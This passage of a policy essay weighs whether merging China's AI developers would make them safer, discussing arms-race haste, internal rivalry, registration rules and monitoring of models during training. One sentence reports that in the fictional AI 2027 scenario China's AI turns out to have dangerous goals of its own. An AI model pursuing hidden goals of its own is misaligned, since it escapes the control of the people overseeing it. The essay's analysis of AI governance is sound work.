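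*AI 2027* does not predict that a merger would make China careful either. In the scenario, Chinese spies and hackers steal an American model, and the DeepCent collective rushes to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, says the arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety. In the happier of the two endings, as summarised on AI 2027's website, the United States combines its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and solves the worst safety problems. China has also centralised its research by then, but its AI turns out to have dangerous goals of its own. The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its authors find plausible. But they evidently think that outside scrutiny and a comfortable lead do more for safety than merging does.

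Rivalry inside the merged developer could also lead to haste. Two teams competing to build the next flagship model would have reason to play down bad test results, much as two fighter institutes have reason to promise more than they can deliver. The head of the company might rush too if a promotion depended on announcing a success before the next Party congress. Lily, one of the ChinaTalk analysts, worries that everyone in China with the expertise to advise the government on AI already has a stake in the race. After a merger, many of the people best qualified to challenge the company's claims would work for it.

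Long delays in the aircraft industry are not encouraging evidence either. The J-10 was delayed partly by a shortage of money, and a delay makes a product safer only if someone uses the time to test it.

Beijing could also slow its developers down without merging them. It already makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, and it could require every developer to pass the same safety test before releasing a powerful model. No company would then fall behind a Chinese competitor by being careful. Officials seem able to bring at least some of the main developers together, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all attended the talks on overseas access, according to The Straits Times.

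A merger would have one advantage over such a rule, which is that it would make models easier to monitor before release. Registration applies when a company offers a model to the public, but a model could do harm while its developer is still training it or using it privately. Inspectors would find it easier to watch one developer with a few large data centres than a dozen with chips scattered across the country and some rented abroad. How much this matters depends on whether the leadership wants to slow AI development, and a merger would not make it want to.

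A merger would leave Chinese developers with fewer domestic rivals, but it could push the United States to develop AI faster. The Cairo Review warns that each government reads the other's growing control over AI companies as a sign of militarisation. American officials would probably see a Chinese merger as the start of a national crash programme, whatever reasons Beijing gave for it, and American developers would have a new argument against pausing. Pooling chips might also help China produce its next large model sooner.
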